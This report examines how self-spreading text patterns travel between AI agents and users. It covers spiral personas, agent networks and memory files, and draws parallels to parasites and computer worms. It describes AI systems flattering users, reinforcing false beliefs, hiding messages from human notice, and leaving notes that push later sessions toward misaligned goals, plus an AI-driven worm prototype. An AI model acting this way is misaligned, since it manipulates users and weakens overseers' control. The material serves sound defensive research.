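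Once a population had settled on a word, the team added agents that always used the other one. On the network with the most uneven connections, overturning the convention typically took 3% of the population if these stubborn agents had the most connections, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had the fewest. Full openness, where every agent could meet every other, sped up agreement, and for most of the models it also made the convention harder to overturn than it was on a network.

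An agent loses nothing by choosing one word over another, so these percentages don't carry over to exploitative patterns, though their order probably does. On the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, a pattern that started with the coordinating agent would have had far more chances to spread than one that started at the edge of the network.

### Private messages and public feeds

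Papadopoulos and colleagues tested three arrangements that differ in openness. Beliefs spread well in private conversations between pairs. In the coding project, they mostly stalled when they had to pass through a go-between. The team had bred those beliefs in a group where the first carrier could reach everyone, so they had not been selected for the ability to pass through a go-between. In the third arrangement, a mock social network modelled on Moltbook, beliefs largely failed to spread.

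The social network test had two stages. In the first, a fresh agent browsed a site whose latest post contained the pattern, and it counted as infected if it saved the pattern in its own files. The researchers then erased its context, moved the site forward two hours, added new posts and let the agent browse again. In this second stage, it had to write a post that could infect the next agent. Long breeding runs on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 produced posts that infected a first agent, but none went on to infect a second, even when the request was harmless and the agents had blank instruction files. In the only partial success, ordinary software did some of the copying.

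Spreading was harder on the public site for several reasons. In a conversation, the carrier has one partner's attention for ten turns and can answer objections, whereas a post competes with everything else on the page. Agents also trusted the site less. In the chain of meetings, telling agents that they were on a social network was enough to lower infection substantially. When infected agents did write posts, they mixed the request with whatever others on the site were discussing, mostly consciousness and digital souls, so little of the request remained.

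The probabilities of the two stages also multiply, so if a post infects 20% of its readers and 20% of those write an equally effective post, *p* is only 4%. But a public post can have many more readers than a conversation has participants. At 4%, a post needs more than 25 readers for the pattern to grow, and at 0.1% it needs more than 1,000. An experiment that follows one reader at a time would probably miss a rate of 0.1%. The failure on the mock site is good evidence that *p* is small there, but it doesn't show that R would stay below 1 on a large site like Moltbook, which had tens of thousands of agents at its peak.

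The mock site may also have given agents unusually little reason to post again. Only six agents had written its posts, and an agent that returned two hours later often recognised the same names.

Evidence from Moltbook fits the negative result. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million posts and found attempts to spread something in about 2,000 of them. In nearly every case, a few accounts wrote most of the related posts, and posts from other accounts ended soon after those few accounts stopped.

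A search of agents' posts could miss some changes in their beliefs. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports that many such changes didn't show in what the agents wrote. It also found that how far beliefs moved depended on competing messages and exposure through peers, as well as on reach. The experiments used networks of only 18 to 42 agents and two random seeds, so they are a rough guide at best.

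Open sharing also reduces the advantage a pattern gains from being copied. On a site where any post can reach any agent, one busy account can spread a message widely without anyone repeating it. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that self-spreading matters most where agents have few connections and a message can reach distant agents only by passing through others. Many small groups joined by private conversations may therefore favour these patterns more than one large public forum.

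### Through the next model's training data

Patterns can also spread more slowly through public text. Developers collect web pages to train new models, and a model trained on pages containing a pattern may become more likely to produce it. Its users may then post the output where the next developer will collect it. Each round takes months or longer. Some people have tried to start this process deliberately. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez found that many manifestos by spiral personas had the stated purpose of getting their ideas into later models' training data.

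*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four pages that web crawlers can reach contained text that AI had written or edited. The share is growing faster than before. Developers can therefore collect a large amount of model output, although they may filter much of it out.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI changes how a model behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on varying amounts of such text. Extra documents about AI systems behaving badly made the models misbehave noticeably more, while extra documents about good behaviour cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

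This is good evidence that writing about AI can shape later models. However, the team added synthetic documents in bulk and measured broad tendencies. A real pattern would make up a tiny part of the web, and it would have to make a model produce something specific in order to return. The closest observed case is the goblin habit at OpenAI, which passed from one model's answers into the training of the next. But that happened inside one company, after a training reward had made the habit common.

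A rough calculation shows what the public version would need. Let *x* be the share of training text that contains the pattern, and suppose a model produces the pattern *m* times as often as it appears in that text. If AI writes a fraction *a* of the next training set and people never write the pattern themselves, its share in that set will be

x(next) = a × m × x.

The pattern grows only if *a* × *m* is more than 1. If AI writes a quarter of the text, *m* has to be above 4. If a model produced the pattern only as often as it appeared in the training data, the pattern's share would fall to a quarter of its previous level with each round of training.

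Some habits exceed that figure, at least under narrow conditions. The lighthouse words that Hamilton and Mimno studied appeared in 3.9% of the training stories they searched and in 88.3% of the stories that models wrote, about 23 times as often. But the datasets were small and curated, and the researchers had asked the models for stories. Nobody has measured *m* for an exploitative pattern. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that training data could give rise to patterns that nobody designed, but they didn't test this, so the full loop remains a conjecture.

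### Where an agent keeps the pattern

Agents in the chain of meetings could save a pattern in the instruction file, which the software loads at the start of every session, or in another file, which agents see only if they open it. The location greatly affected what happened at the next meeting.

| Where the carrier kept the pattern | Share of carriers | Passed it on | Carrier failed to spread it | Other agent failed to adopt it |
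|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

By the 1/*p* rule, each carrier must meet about two new agents if the pattern is in the instruction file, or about six if it is in another file.

Most of the gap comes from carriers that never properly tried to spread the pattern. An agent that starts with the pattern among its instructions treats it as part of its task, while an agent with the pattern in another file may not open the file, or may take it for an old note and ignore it. Among the carriers that did try, success rates were much closer, at about 71% for the instruction file and 55% for other files.

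The comparison is weaker because the agents chose where to save the pattern. An agent that put it in a less prominent file may have been less convinced by it to begin with, or may have saved a weaker version. A better test would randomly assign identical text to different files. Still, many carriers never raised the subject, which is what we would expect if automatic loading is the main cause.

Ordinary chatbots now have something similar. *PersistBench* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all carry memories between conversations, and that assistants commonly place these memories in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. The system prompt was also the favourable location in the chain experiment. But these memories normally serve one user, so a pattern stored there still reaches other people only if that user passes it on.

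Agents can also sustain an idea by reinforcing it in one another. Banerjee and Moghaddas added permanent believers to their simulated networks until a claim took over, then gradually withdrew them. Everyone still believed the claim after the last permanent believer was removed, because each agent still had believing neighbours. The effect was largest for implausible claims, which were hard to establish but almost as hard to dislodge as plausible ones. However, the simulation recorded each agent's belief, so it doesn't show that agents would remember the claim without stored notes.

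### Did memory cause the spiral personas?

Some users credited ChatGPT's memory of past chats with helping their personas emerge, but OpenAI added that feature on April 10, 2025, after the surge had begun. The company might have been testing it in the weeks before, though Lopez doubts the tests were large enough to explain the surge.

The dates suggest that memory didn't trigger the personas, but it may still have kept them going. Once ChatGPT could draw on earlier chats, a persona could reappear in a new conversation without the user pasting in a description of it. But activity fell in August when OpenAI briefly withdrew GPT-4o. The withdrawal presumably left users' old chats in place, so memory seems to have been less effective at sustaining the personas without that model. Comparing users who had memory switched on with similar users who didn't would help show whether it sustained the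 personas, but only OpenAI has the records.

Later studies have tested whether memory makes models more likely to agree with a user's mistakes, a tendency called sycophancy, but not whether it helps personas recruit people. Sycophancy is relevant because Lopez considered most spiral personas parasitic mainly for reinforcing their users' false beliefs.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 users. Models tended to become more agreeable when given this material, and the largest increases came with stored user profiles.

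Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, looked for the reason. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals. They then asked a model a question on the same subject, giving it either the whole conversation or notes made from it by one of three commercial memory systems. They counted how often the model answered correctly without any history but gave an answer matching the user's mistake with it.

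On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's mistake 5.7% of the time when given the whole conversation and between 18.1% and 41.2% of the time when given the notes. On science and medicine, the rate rose much less, from 1.1% to at most 3.7%. All five models tested became more sycophantic with memory.

The likely cause is that memory systems shorten a conversation to a few statements, which often record what the user believed but omit the assistant's objections. With one system, the model adopted the user's moral mistake more than 40% of the time whether the assistant had supported or criticised it, with almost no difference between the two. The figure fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the criticism.

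A false belief can come back stronger in a later session because the memory system saved the belief without the correction. The study used artificial conversations, and the beliefs contained no request to pass them on, so it is better evidence about the harm a pattern might do than about its spread. Evidence from long-term use is scarce. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a lack of studies that follow people over time in mental health support, where accumulated context gives an assistant more chances to misread what a user needs.

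### From a rare note to a common habit

Memory might also make an unusual goal common among an AI's later sessions. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a hypothetical AI that only occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. On one of those occasions, it leaves a note urging later sessions to care about the issue. Sessions that read the note become more likely to add to it. Goals that concern the long-term future are especially likely to spread this way, because they give an AI a reason to influence its successors.

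Tests before release might miss this, since the goal would be rare at that stage and a developer can't easily reproduce months of accumulated notes. Redwood Research called the risk speculative and knew of no clear examples. A closer example has since appeared on the OpenAI message board of July 2026, where agents used shared storage to pass on a mistaken belief about their test and the habit of working for the group. But most of that happened over a few days, among agents running at the same time.

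Training puts much stronger pressure on a model's behaviour than the occasional survival of a note does, so if training hasn't produced a dangerous goal, note-keeping seems unlikely to. This argument is weaker if a developer works hard to suppress such goals during training but doesn't monitor what the model writes in its memory.

### Spores and saved files

Many parasites have a durable stage that lets them survive until they reach a host. The bacterium that causes anthrax forms spores, which don't feed or grow but can survive for decades in soil. If a grazing animal takes them in, they become active again. British scientists tested anthrax weapons on the Scottish island of Gruinard in 1942 and 1943, and its soil still contained live spores more than 35 years later.

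Surviving longer without a host helps a microbe much more when hosts are rare than when they are always close by. If hosts arrive at an average rate *c* and waiting microbes die at a rate *d*, the chance that a host arrives in time is *c* / (*c* + *d*). Suppose a host passes once every 100 days on average. A microbe that lasts two days on average has about a 2% chance of meeting one, while a spore that lasts ten years on average has about a 97% chance.

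A saved file does the same for a pattern of text. A conversation may end within an hour, but a file can remain until somebody starts another agent. It can bring a pattern back after every active carrier has lost it, and the new outbreak would be a copy of the first even if nobody remembered it.

According to Lopez, people often shared guides to making "spores", which preserve particular spiral personas. Most users kept the spores they made to themselves, but some distributed them widely.

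Unlike spores, text files don't wear out, but the models that read them change, and a description that worked on GPT-4o may have little effect on a later model. A file also does nothing until a person opens it or software loads it. Most patterns that agents kept outside the instruction file failed at or near this step.

### What sharing and memory are good for

Developers will keep adding memory because assistants need it. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) explains that models without lasting memory can't act as assistants over days, weeks or months. Assistants also have to update what they remember as a person's circumstances change, which existing tests hardly measure. An assistant that forgot everything after each session would carry no pattern into the next one, but its user would have to explain a medical condition or a half-finished project again every time.

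Memory can also correct mistakes. When the user in Bensal and colleagues' conversations had been right, the stored notes led models to correct a wrong answer in 72% to 87% of cases on moral questions and about 40% on science and medicine. On science and medicine, giving the model the full conversation worked equally well. The team also found that including the assistant's side of the conversation in the notes, or summarising the whole exchange, reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts. Some of the harm therefore comes from how these systems take notes, and developers could reduce it without giving up memory.

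Cutting off memory can make oversight harder. Redwood Research suggests having a second copy of an AI, without access to the stored notes, watch for bad behaviour. Such a monitor couldn't adopt a pattern from the notes, but it might lack the context to recognise harmful actions.

Sharing has similar benefits. Agents on a large software project need to divide up the work and tell one another what they have changed. But a channel that lets in useful messages can also let in harmful ones, just as microbes take in useful genes and parasitic DNA by the same routes. Communication can also help remove harmful patterns. When Papadopoulos and colleagues gave agents a short warning about self-spreading ideas, the warned agents often persuaded the carriers they met to remove the pattern from their own instructions, which could not have happened if the carriers had been cut off from other agents.

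## Would patterns that keep returning harm their hosts?

An exploitative pattern harms its hosts by definition, but the harm could range from a few wasted minutes to a breakdown. Biologists have a theory of how much harm parasites should evolve to do, and Douglas has applied it to AI personas. It predicts that patterns will be milder when their spread depends on the host continuing to function. The evidence from living parasites is mixed, and nobody has tested the theory on AI patterns.

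### How much harm spreads best

Biologists once expected parasites to become harmless in time, because a parasite loses its home when it kills its host. Acevedo, Dillemuth and colleagues (2019), in *Virulence-driven trade-offs in disease transmission*, explain that this view fell out of favour for lack of evidence. Since the early 1980s most theorists have assumed instead that some harm is unavoidable. A parasite multiplies by using its host's resources, and one that multiplies faster does more damage but also reaches more new hosts. The usual formula is

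R₀ = β(α) / (μ + α + γ).

R₀ is the reproduction number when everyone else can still be infected. The virulence, α, is the rate at which the parasite kills its hosts, μ is the rate at which hosts die of other causes, and γ is the rate at which they recover. Infections end at the sum of these three rates, so an infection lasts 1/(μ + α + γ) on average. The transmission rate, β(α), is how many hosts an infected host infects per day, and it depends on α.

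Suppose μ is 0.02 per day, γ is 0.08, and β(α) = α/(α + 0.1). Transmission then rises with virulence but levels off at one new host a day.

| Virulence, α | New hosts per day | Average length of infection | Share of hosts killed | R₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 9.1 days | 9% | 0.8 |
| 0.025 | 0.2 | 8 days | 20% | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 days | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 days | 80% | 1.6 |
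| 1 | 0.91 | 0.9 days | 91% | 0.8 |

The mildest and harshest strains both die out. The strain that spreads best is intermediate in severity, but it still kills half its hosts.

The result depends on the shape of β(α), the curve relating transmission to virulence. As *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* points out, parasites evolve to be as harmful as they can if transmission keeps rising in proportion to virulence. If harm brings no extra transmission, the mildest strain wins. Without a measurement of the curve, the theory can therefore predict almost any level of harm.

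For an AI pattern, the equivalent of host death is anything that stops a host from passing it on, such as a user going into hospital or a company shutting down an agent. Other harm doesn't count towards α. A user might lose their savings and friends because of a persona but keep posting, and the formula gives no reason to expect that kind of harm to decline.

### Myxoma virus in rabbits

The best-known case began in 1950, when scientists in Australia released myxoma virus to control European rabbits. The virus travels mainly on the mouthparts of biting insects. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) reports that the released strain killed up to 99.8% of infected rabbits. Slightly less deadly strains soon outcompeted it, because mosquitoes had more time to bite a rabbit that lived longer. For the next 30 years, most samples were of a middle grade that killed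 70% to 95% of laboratory rabbits.

Tests with mosquitoes suggested why. A strain from the grade that killed 50% to 70% of rabbits spread best. The harshest strain killed rabbits too soon to spread as well, and the mildest spread poorly, probably because the rabbits' immune systems quickly controlled it.

The rabbits also evolved resistance. At one site, the share killed by a standard strain fell from 90% to 26% over seven yearly epidemics. According to *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain*, this resistance probably favoured more virulent strains again.

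A landowner in France released a different strain in 1952, and the same thing happened as it spread across Europe, though at a different pace. Genome sequences show that the viruses became milder by more than one route. Kerr and colleagues conclude that different mutations led to similar levels of harm, which makes this a case of convergence in virulence.

It is less clear that the rabbit data confirm the formula as written above. *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* notes that the 1982 analysis that made the case famous assumed all strains were equally transmissible. In that analysis, mild strains did worse because rabbits recovered from them sooner, so γ depended on α. A later analysis, using data in which harsher strains were usually more transmissible, also found that intermediate virulence was best.

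### Doubts about the theory

Ebert and Bull (2003), in *Challenging the trade-off model for the evolution of virulence*, object that the myxoma case was unnatural because people had chosen an extremely deadly strain and released it into a species that wasn't its normal host. The strain's decline in virulence therefore doesn't show that selection would fine-tune harm within the normal range.

They also argue that the harm a parasite does often has little effect on its spread. Poliovirus lives in the gut, where it does no obvious damage, and causes disease when it gets into the nervous system. More than 99% of infections cause no symptoms. HIV passes to new hosts mostly within months of infection, years before it kills an untreated patient. Selection for better transmission would do little to make either virus milder.

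Spiral personas may be more like polio than myxoma. Lopez found that full psychosis was uncommon among users with these personas and considered many cases fairly harmless. If users who stay well do most of the spreading, a few breakdowns would barely lower R₀, so the pattern could keep causing breakdowns indefinitely.

Few studies test the theory directly. Acevedo and colleagues searched more than 6,000 papers and found 29 usable studies. Parasites that multiplied faster did more harm and also spread more, as the theory assumes. But the nine studies that compared harm with transmission directly showed no clear relationship. *Growth rate, transmission mode and virulence in human pathogens* (Leggett, Cornwallis and colleagues, 2017) compared 61 species and found that slower-growing pathogens were more virulent, the opposite of what the theory suggests.

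Some of this may be a measurement problem. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* (Cressler, McLeod and colleagues, 2015) points out that experiments seldom measure the quantities in the formula. For example, researchers often record weight loss or anaemia rather than the rate at which hosts die.

### Parasites that need a working host

The theory is better at predicting how harm varies with the way a parasite spreads. A parasite that passes from parent to offspring needs its host to survive and breed, so it should evolve to be mild. Cressler and colleagues find strong support for this in comparisons and experiments. Parasites became less harmful when researchers made them rely more on this route, and more harmful when researchers made them rely more on spreading between unrelated hosts. *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus* reports the same effect in plants.

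The evidence is mixed on whether parasites also evolve to do more harm when insects spread them. The argument that they should is that a mosquito can bite a host too sick to move, but later models found that this doesn't hold in general.

In models, virulence also depends on the stage of an epidemic, with parasites more harmful early on, when new hosts are plentiful, and milder later. Cressler and colleagues describe an experiment with a virus that infects bacteria, in which a harsher strain dominated at first and a milder one took over as infection became common.

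People shouldn't count on patterns that keep returning to become gentler each time. When a pattern arises independently, selection hasn't yet acted on it, so the harm its first version does depends on the accident that produced it. If developers remove each outbreak early, the pattern may also never reach the stage at which milder versions would win. Developers still have reason to remove outbreaks, since after 30 years the most common myxoma virus strains in Australia still killed most rabbits that hadn't evolved resistance.

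### Parasites that can wait

Anthrax spores can survive in soil for decades, and anthrax is very deadly. The "sit-and-wait" hypothesis holds that these traits go together because a parasite that can survive outside a host loses less by killing one.

Walther and Ewald (2004), in *Pathogen survival in the external environment and the evolution of virulence*, found this pattern among human respiratory diseases. Smallpox virus and the tuberculosis bacterium last much longer outside the body than common cold viruses and are much deadlier. *The Sit-and-Wait Hypothesis in Bacterial Pathogens* found only a weak correlation, possibly due to chance, among eight species. But all eight were durable and deadly, so the sample was unlikely to show a difference.

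Rafaluk-Mohr (2019), in *The relationship between parasite virulence and environmental persistence*, combined the published data and found that more durable bacteria and fungi tended to be more virulent, while more durable viruses tended to be less so. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* notes that this analysis had only eight datasets. It lists 22 studies of parasites that spread through the environment and finds no common relationship between virulence and transmission.

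Recent experiments have also produced conflicting results. Rayner, Lavenir and colleagues (2024), in *Variation in bacterial pathotype is consistent with the sit-and-wait hypothesis*, dried 68 samples of a pig bacterium onto plastic. The disease-causing types typically survived about five days longer than the harmless ones. But the 39 disease-causing samples are related to one another, so they count as far fewer than 39 independent cases (Galton's problem). Silva and Koella (2025), in *Virulence Evolution*, found the opposite in a mosquito parasite, whose more virulent lines were worse at infecting new hosts after 90 days in storage.

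One explanation for results like Silva and Koella's is that a parasite has limited resources, and those it uses to grow inside a host can't help it survive outside one. Text doesn't face this trade-off, since a harmful message lasts as long on a disk as a harmless one. Saved text might therefore fit the sit-and-wait hypothesis better than viruses do, although people can delete a file once they recognise it as harmful.

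### Douglas's predictions for AI personas

*Persona Parasitology* applies the same reasoning to the routes that AI patterns use.

| Route | What the pattern needs from a person | Harm to people that Douglas expects |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting relationship with one user | To keep coming back for weeks or months | Low, perhaps even a benefit |
| Posts that recruit other users | To function long enough to post | Higher |
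| Text that gets into training data | To upload it once | Potentially the highest |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | Unclear, since nothing selects against it |

The argument about lasting relationships is weaker than it looks, because a persona that never leaves its user produces no copies elsewhere, so selection has little effect on it. The biological evidence for mildness comes mostly from parasites that pass from parent to offspring. The nearest AI counterpart may be a persona that its user carries from one model to the next. That persona does need its user to remain willing and able to move it.

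Douglas also notes that on public sites, a user's breakdown may attract attention and so help the pattern spread. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, harmful content generally spread less well between AI systems, but this was because models were less likely to accept it, not because it disabled the models carrying it. Such selectivity would give little protection against harm that a model failed to detect.

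One of Douglas's four predictions is that strains will specialise by route. Some would maintain long relationships while others burned out quickly, and some would attract people with no interest in mysticism. At a minimum, seeds should produce more seeds, and spores more spores. Douglas named late 2026 as the time to check. It would be evidence against strong selection if the personas still all looked alike by then. If individual personas were using several routes at once, the comparison with parasites would be less useful.

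As of early December 2026, nobody has published such a check. The little evidence available is informal and covers the number of personas, not whether they have specialised. A Reddit moderator who commented on the essay had the impression that posts of this kind had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number, but hadn't counted them. Someone else tracking individual cases found about half still active in December 2025. Another commenter on the essay thought that new cases had stopped forming in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone.

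If the personas have become rare, finding no specialised strains would mean little. Douglas accepts that a small population with generations lasting days or weeks has had few chances to diverge. There is also a theoretical difficulty. Lion (2018) argues in *Beyond R0 maximisation* that the strain with the highest R₀ is sure to win only in simple models, which rule out the evolution of diverse strains. Models with several transmission routes or varied hosts allow diversity, but R₀ alone no longer predicts the outcome.

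Douglas also expects personas to converge on features that help them survive a move between models, such as wanting to continue existing, campaigning for AI rights, and spreading seeds. Decorations such as spirals should change more freely, unless they also help. The experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues support only part of this. Some patterns kept recruiting agents while their content drifted, as Douglas would expect. But one of these patterns lost its message about AI rights, and some mystical imagery was common in new texts from several models even without selection.

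Another prediction is that if companies suppress the personas, subtler ones will appear within months, using new symbols and less closely watched channels. In 2025, Lopez had already found encoded messages and talk of avoiding human notice. These show that personas can produce evasive text, but not that evasive personas replaced the others after a company blocked them. Nobody has published a comparison of personas before and after such a block.

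Douglas is least sure of the prediction that very mild cases will become more common, severe ones will continue, and fewer will fall in between. Public reports can't be used to test this because they miss most of the quiet cases, and nobody has published a better measure.

### Where the comparison may fail

Douglas lists several differences from biology that could make these predictions wrong. Text can recombine freely, so a persona can borrow from any other and strains may not stay separate. Douglas guesses that this will matter less than it seems, partly because a strong sense of identity appears to help personas spread. Models can also reason about what might work, which could make adaptation faster and more directed than it is in parasites. People control how models are trained and what platforms allow, so they can change the conditions while the patterns are adapting.

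The remaining difference is that companies replace models within months. Douglas suggests that this might favour patterns that work on any model, or might wipe out many lineages. Under the trade-off theory, short-lived hosts might also favour more harm, because a parasite gains little by sparing a host it will soon lose anyway. In the worked example, if hosts die or recover for other reasons at a rate of 0.4 per day instead of 0.1, the best value of α doubles to 0.2. Cressler and colleagues report conflicting experimental results, so this is only a possibility.

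A more basic objection, from a commenter on the essay, is that AI systems don't evolve by natural selection. Developers set a model's weights by training it to predict text or earn rewards, and copies of those weights contain no errors for selection to act on. Parasitic behaviour would then be a by-product of training.

That is a good argument against treating models as the parasites, but Douglas's replicator is the pattern of information, which does change as people and models pass it on. Papadopoulos and colleagues found some evidence that selection adapted their patterns in longer runs. So selection can act on this kind of text, although that doesn't show it shaped the spiral personas.

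Another commenter offered an explanation that fits those personas better. A model may have learned to produce vaguely spiritual talk because some users responded well to it. The seeds and the messages between AIs would then have little effect. This would explain why cases jumped after an update to GPT-4o and fell when OpenAI withdrew the model. Harm would also depend mainly on what developers reward in training, and much less on how the personas spread.

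Deliberate planning would change the predictions again. A capable AI might adopt parasitic tactics because they served its goals, and drop them when they stopped working. It could also tailor a message to its audience without waiting for chance variations to succeed. One commenter in the discussion, though very unsure, argued that selection would still shape much of what spreads, as it has in human culture, where people kept ways of preparing food that worked without knowing why. The commenter added that selection has an advantage when developers screen for bad intentions, because personas that sincerely mean well would pass, and some of them might still spread at their users' expense.

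Researchers could test these explanations by comparing harm across routes of spread and across models. If selection shapes the patterns, those that spread through public posts should harm users more than those that depend on a lasting relationship, even on the same model. If training is mainly responsible, harm should vary by model and depend little on the route.

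## Does removing single cases stop the next one?

A company that finds an exploitative pattern can delete it or change the conditions that let such patterns start and spread. Deletion may end an outbreak, but it doesn't stop new patterns from appearing and spreading. People have used both approaches against diseases and computer worms for much longer than against AI patterns. Their experience suggests that removing cases works permanently only when nothing remains that can produce new ones.

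### HIV and smallpox

HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, descends from SIV, a group of viruses that infect other primates. *High GUD Incidence in the Early 20th Century* counts 12 groups of HIV as of 2010. Each began when SIV passed separately from another primate to a human. Eight came from sooty mangabeys, a West African monkey, and four from chimpanzees or gorillas. Only 4 of the 12 groups caused epidemics. One of those, group M, accounts for more than 98% of infections in the HIV-1 pandemic, according to *The Gene Encoding the Antisense Protein ASP of HIV-1*.

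If doctors could cure everyone infected with HIV-1 group M, they would end most of the pandemic, but the primate viruses it came from would remain. More than 40 primate species carry these viruses, called SIVs. *Examination of the APOBEC3 Barrier to Cross Species Transmission of Primate Lentiviruses* names the only three species known to have passed them to people: chimpanzees, gorillas and sooty mangabeys. *Under the Radar* estimates that 2.3% of people in Cameroon have been exposed to SIV. In villages where poachers hunt primates for meat, the figure is between 7.8% and 17.1%.

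In a country of more than 25 million people, 2.3% is over half a million. Nearly all of those exposures must have led to no further spread. So the 4 epidemics among 12 known groups don't mean that a crossing has a one in three chance of starting an epidemic. Doctors mostly notice the crossings that spread at least a little, and they can miss some of those. Researchers have identified only two group P virus sequences.

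People had been hunting primates long before the AIDS pandemic, so the virus crossing into humans can't by itself explain the pandemic's timing. *High GUD Incidence* points to genital ulcers, which make HIV easier to pass on during sex and were so common in the early twentieth century that new strains had an unusually good chance of spreading. The APOBEC3 paper adds that colonial medical programmes reused syringes and that sex workers had more clients. In the outbreak formula, the candidates were already there and the reproduction number, R, rose. Clean syringes would have worked against all 12 HIV groups, including any unidentified ones.

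The smallpox virus infected only people, so once the last chain of infection ended, nothing in nature could start another. Health workers traced cases and vaccinated the people around them. The last natural case occurred in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

The lack of an animal source made it possible to eradicate smallpox, but it wasn't enough by itself. Measles has no animal source either, and it still circulates. Smallpox was also easy to recognise, and survivors were immune. The vaccine gave lasting protection, so the campaign made many potential hosts resistant as well as removing cases. HIV can go unnoticed for years and has no vaccine, so it would be hard to eradicate even if no other primate carried a similar virus.

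Stored copies of the smallpox virus remained a danger after it stopped spreading naturally. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory in her building. Two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, still hold the virus. Countries have stopped routine vaccination, so most younger people have no protection. Koonin and colleagues similarly expect hosts to lose a defence once the parasite is gone.

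AI patterns seem closer to HIV in this respect. Several companies' models produce some of the same mystical themes without copying them from one another, and saved descriptions of personas remain on public websites. But a theme alone is not enough to make a pattern that spreads, just as most exposures to SIV do not cause an epidemic.

### One platform after another

Self-copying programs have also returned many times, because people keep writing them. In 1971 the engineer Bob Thomas wrote Creeper, an experimental program that travelled between computers on ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Elk Cloner spread on Apple II floppy disks in 1982 and Brain on IBM PC disks in 1986. The Morris worm spread through Unix computers on the early internet in 1988. Programmers later wrote others for Word documents (Concept, 1995), mobile phones (Cabir, 2004), MySpace profiles (Samy, 2005) and internet-connected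 cameras (Mirai, 2016).

Deleting every copy of Elk Cloner wouldn't have prevented Brain, a different program for a different machine. Both platforms would run or copy code from elsewhere, often without anyone's approval.

This history is evidence that people repeatedly invent self-spreading programs, but not that such programs arise spontaneously. The inventions weren't fully independent either, since later programmers could read about earlier viruses and worms. If nobody is trying to make exploitative patterns, an AI ecosystem might produce them much less often than people have produced worms.

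### Closing the AutoRun route

Windows used to have a feature called AutoRun that could start a program when somebody plugged in a USB drive. A worm could copy itself onto the drive and run when the drive was plugged into another computer. The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011) reports that families of malicious software, including Conficker, owed much of their prominence to this feature.

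Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool was already scanning computers for known malware, including particular worms, and deleting what it found. In February 2011, the company also released an update that stopped AutoRun from launching programs from USB drives on Windows XP and Vista. Microsoft's *Autorun-related malware declines and the June 2011 security bulletin release* (2011) reports that by May, the tool was finding 59% fewer infections per scanned computer on XP than in 2010, and 74% fewer on Vista. The Register adds that the two systems had 1.3 million fewer infections in the three months after the change than in the three months before.

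l33tdawg (2011), in *Autorun infections drop by over one million after Microsoft security update*, breaks down the fall between January and May by version of Windows. Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* supplies two useful comparisons, versions that the update didn't change.

| Version of Windows | Effect of the February update | Change in AutoRun-related infections |
|---|---|---|
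| Vista Service Pack 2 | Closed the route | Down 82% |
| Vista Service Pack 1 | Closed the route | Down 68% |
| XP Service Pack 3 | Closed the route | Down 62% |
| XP Service Pack 2 | None, since Microsoft no longer supported it | Little change |
| Windows 7 | None, since the route was already closed | Little change |

If these worms had been dying out anyway, infections should have fallen on XP Service Pack 2 as well. The comparison isn't perfect, because people who run an unsupported system may be careless in other ways. The figures also cover only malware that used AutoRun, so they would exclude any other malware that criminals wrote after giving up on USB drives. They show that closing the route worked against the programs that used it, but not that infections fell overall.

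Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) explains that XP and Vista users could get the fix from 2009, but they had to look for it. In February 2011 Microsoft began offering it as an optional update, and later made it install automatically. The large fall in infections came only after that.

If a fraction *f* of potential hosts is immune and everyone mixes evenly, R falls to R × (1 − *f*), so an outbreak dies out once *f* is above 1 − 1/R. That threshold is half the hosts when R is 2 and 80% when R is 5. A fix mainly helps the people who install it until it is widespread enough to reduce everyone else's exposure too. l33tdawg reports that Microsoft saw significantly fewer attempts to infect neighbouring systems that already had protection.

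Closing one route doesn't stop a program that has several. Graham Cluley's *USB Autorun malware on the wane* notes that some AutoRun malware had other ways to spread. Conficker, for example, could also get in by guessing weak passwords or through a Windows networking flaw that Microsoft had patched shortly before the worm appeared in 2008.

A worm that could find new routes by itself would be even harder to stop this way. Mogensen (2026) reports in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* that researchers built a prototype in an isolated virtual environment. A freely available AI model drove the worm, and the researchers warned that the world was unprepared for such threats. David Lie, a professor who was not directly involved, said that AI-driven worms can learn and don't rely on a single weakness, which suggests that patching one flaw at a time may not be enough. Lie also expects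 AI to help defenders fix flaws, and Page (2026) reports in *You can't patch your way out of it* that some experts see no reason to panic.

### Warning the agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the nearest equivalent of the AutoRun update for AI patterns. In their chain of meetings, they added a warning to agents' instructions that self-spreading ideas had infected others, and that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of such an idea. They used the first version they generated, without tuning it. Action patterns that had been infecting about half the agents they met then stopped spreading.

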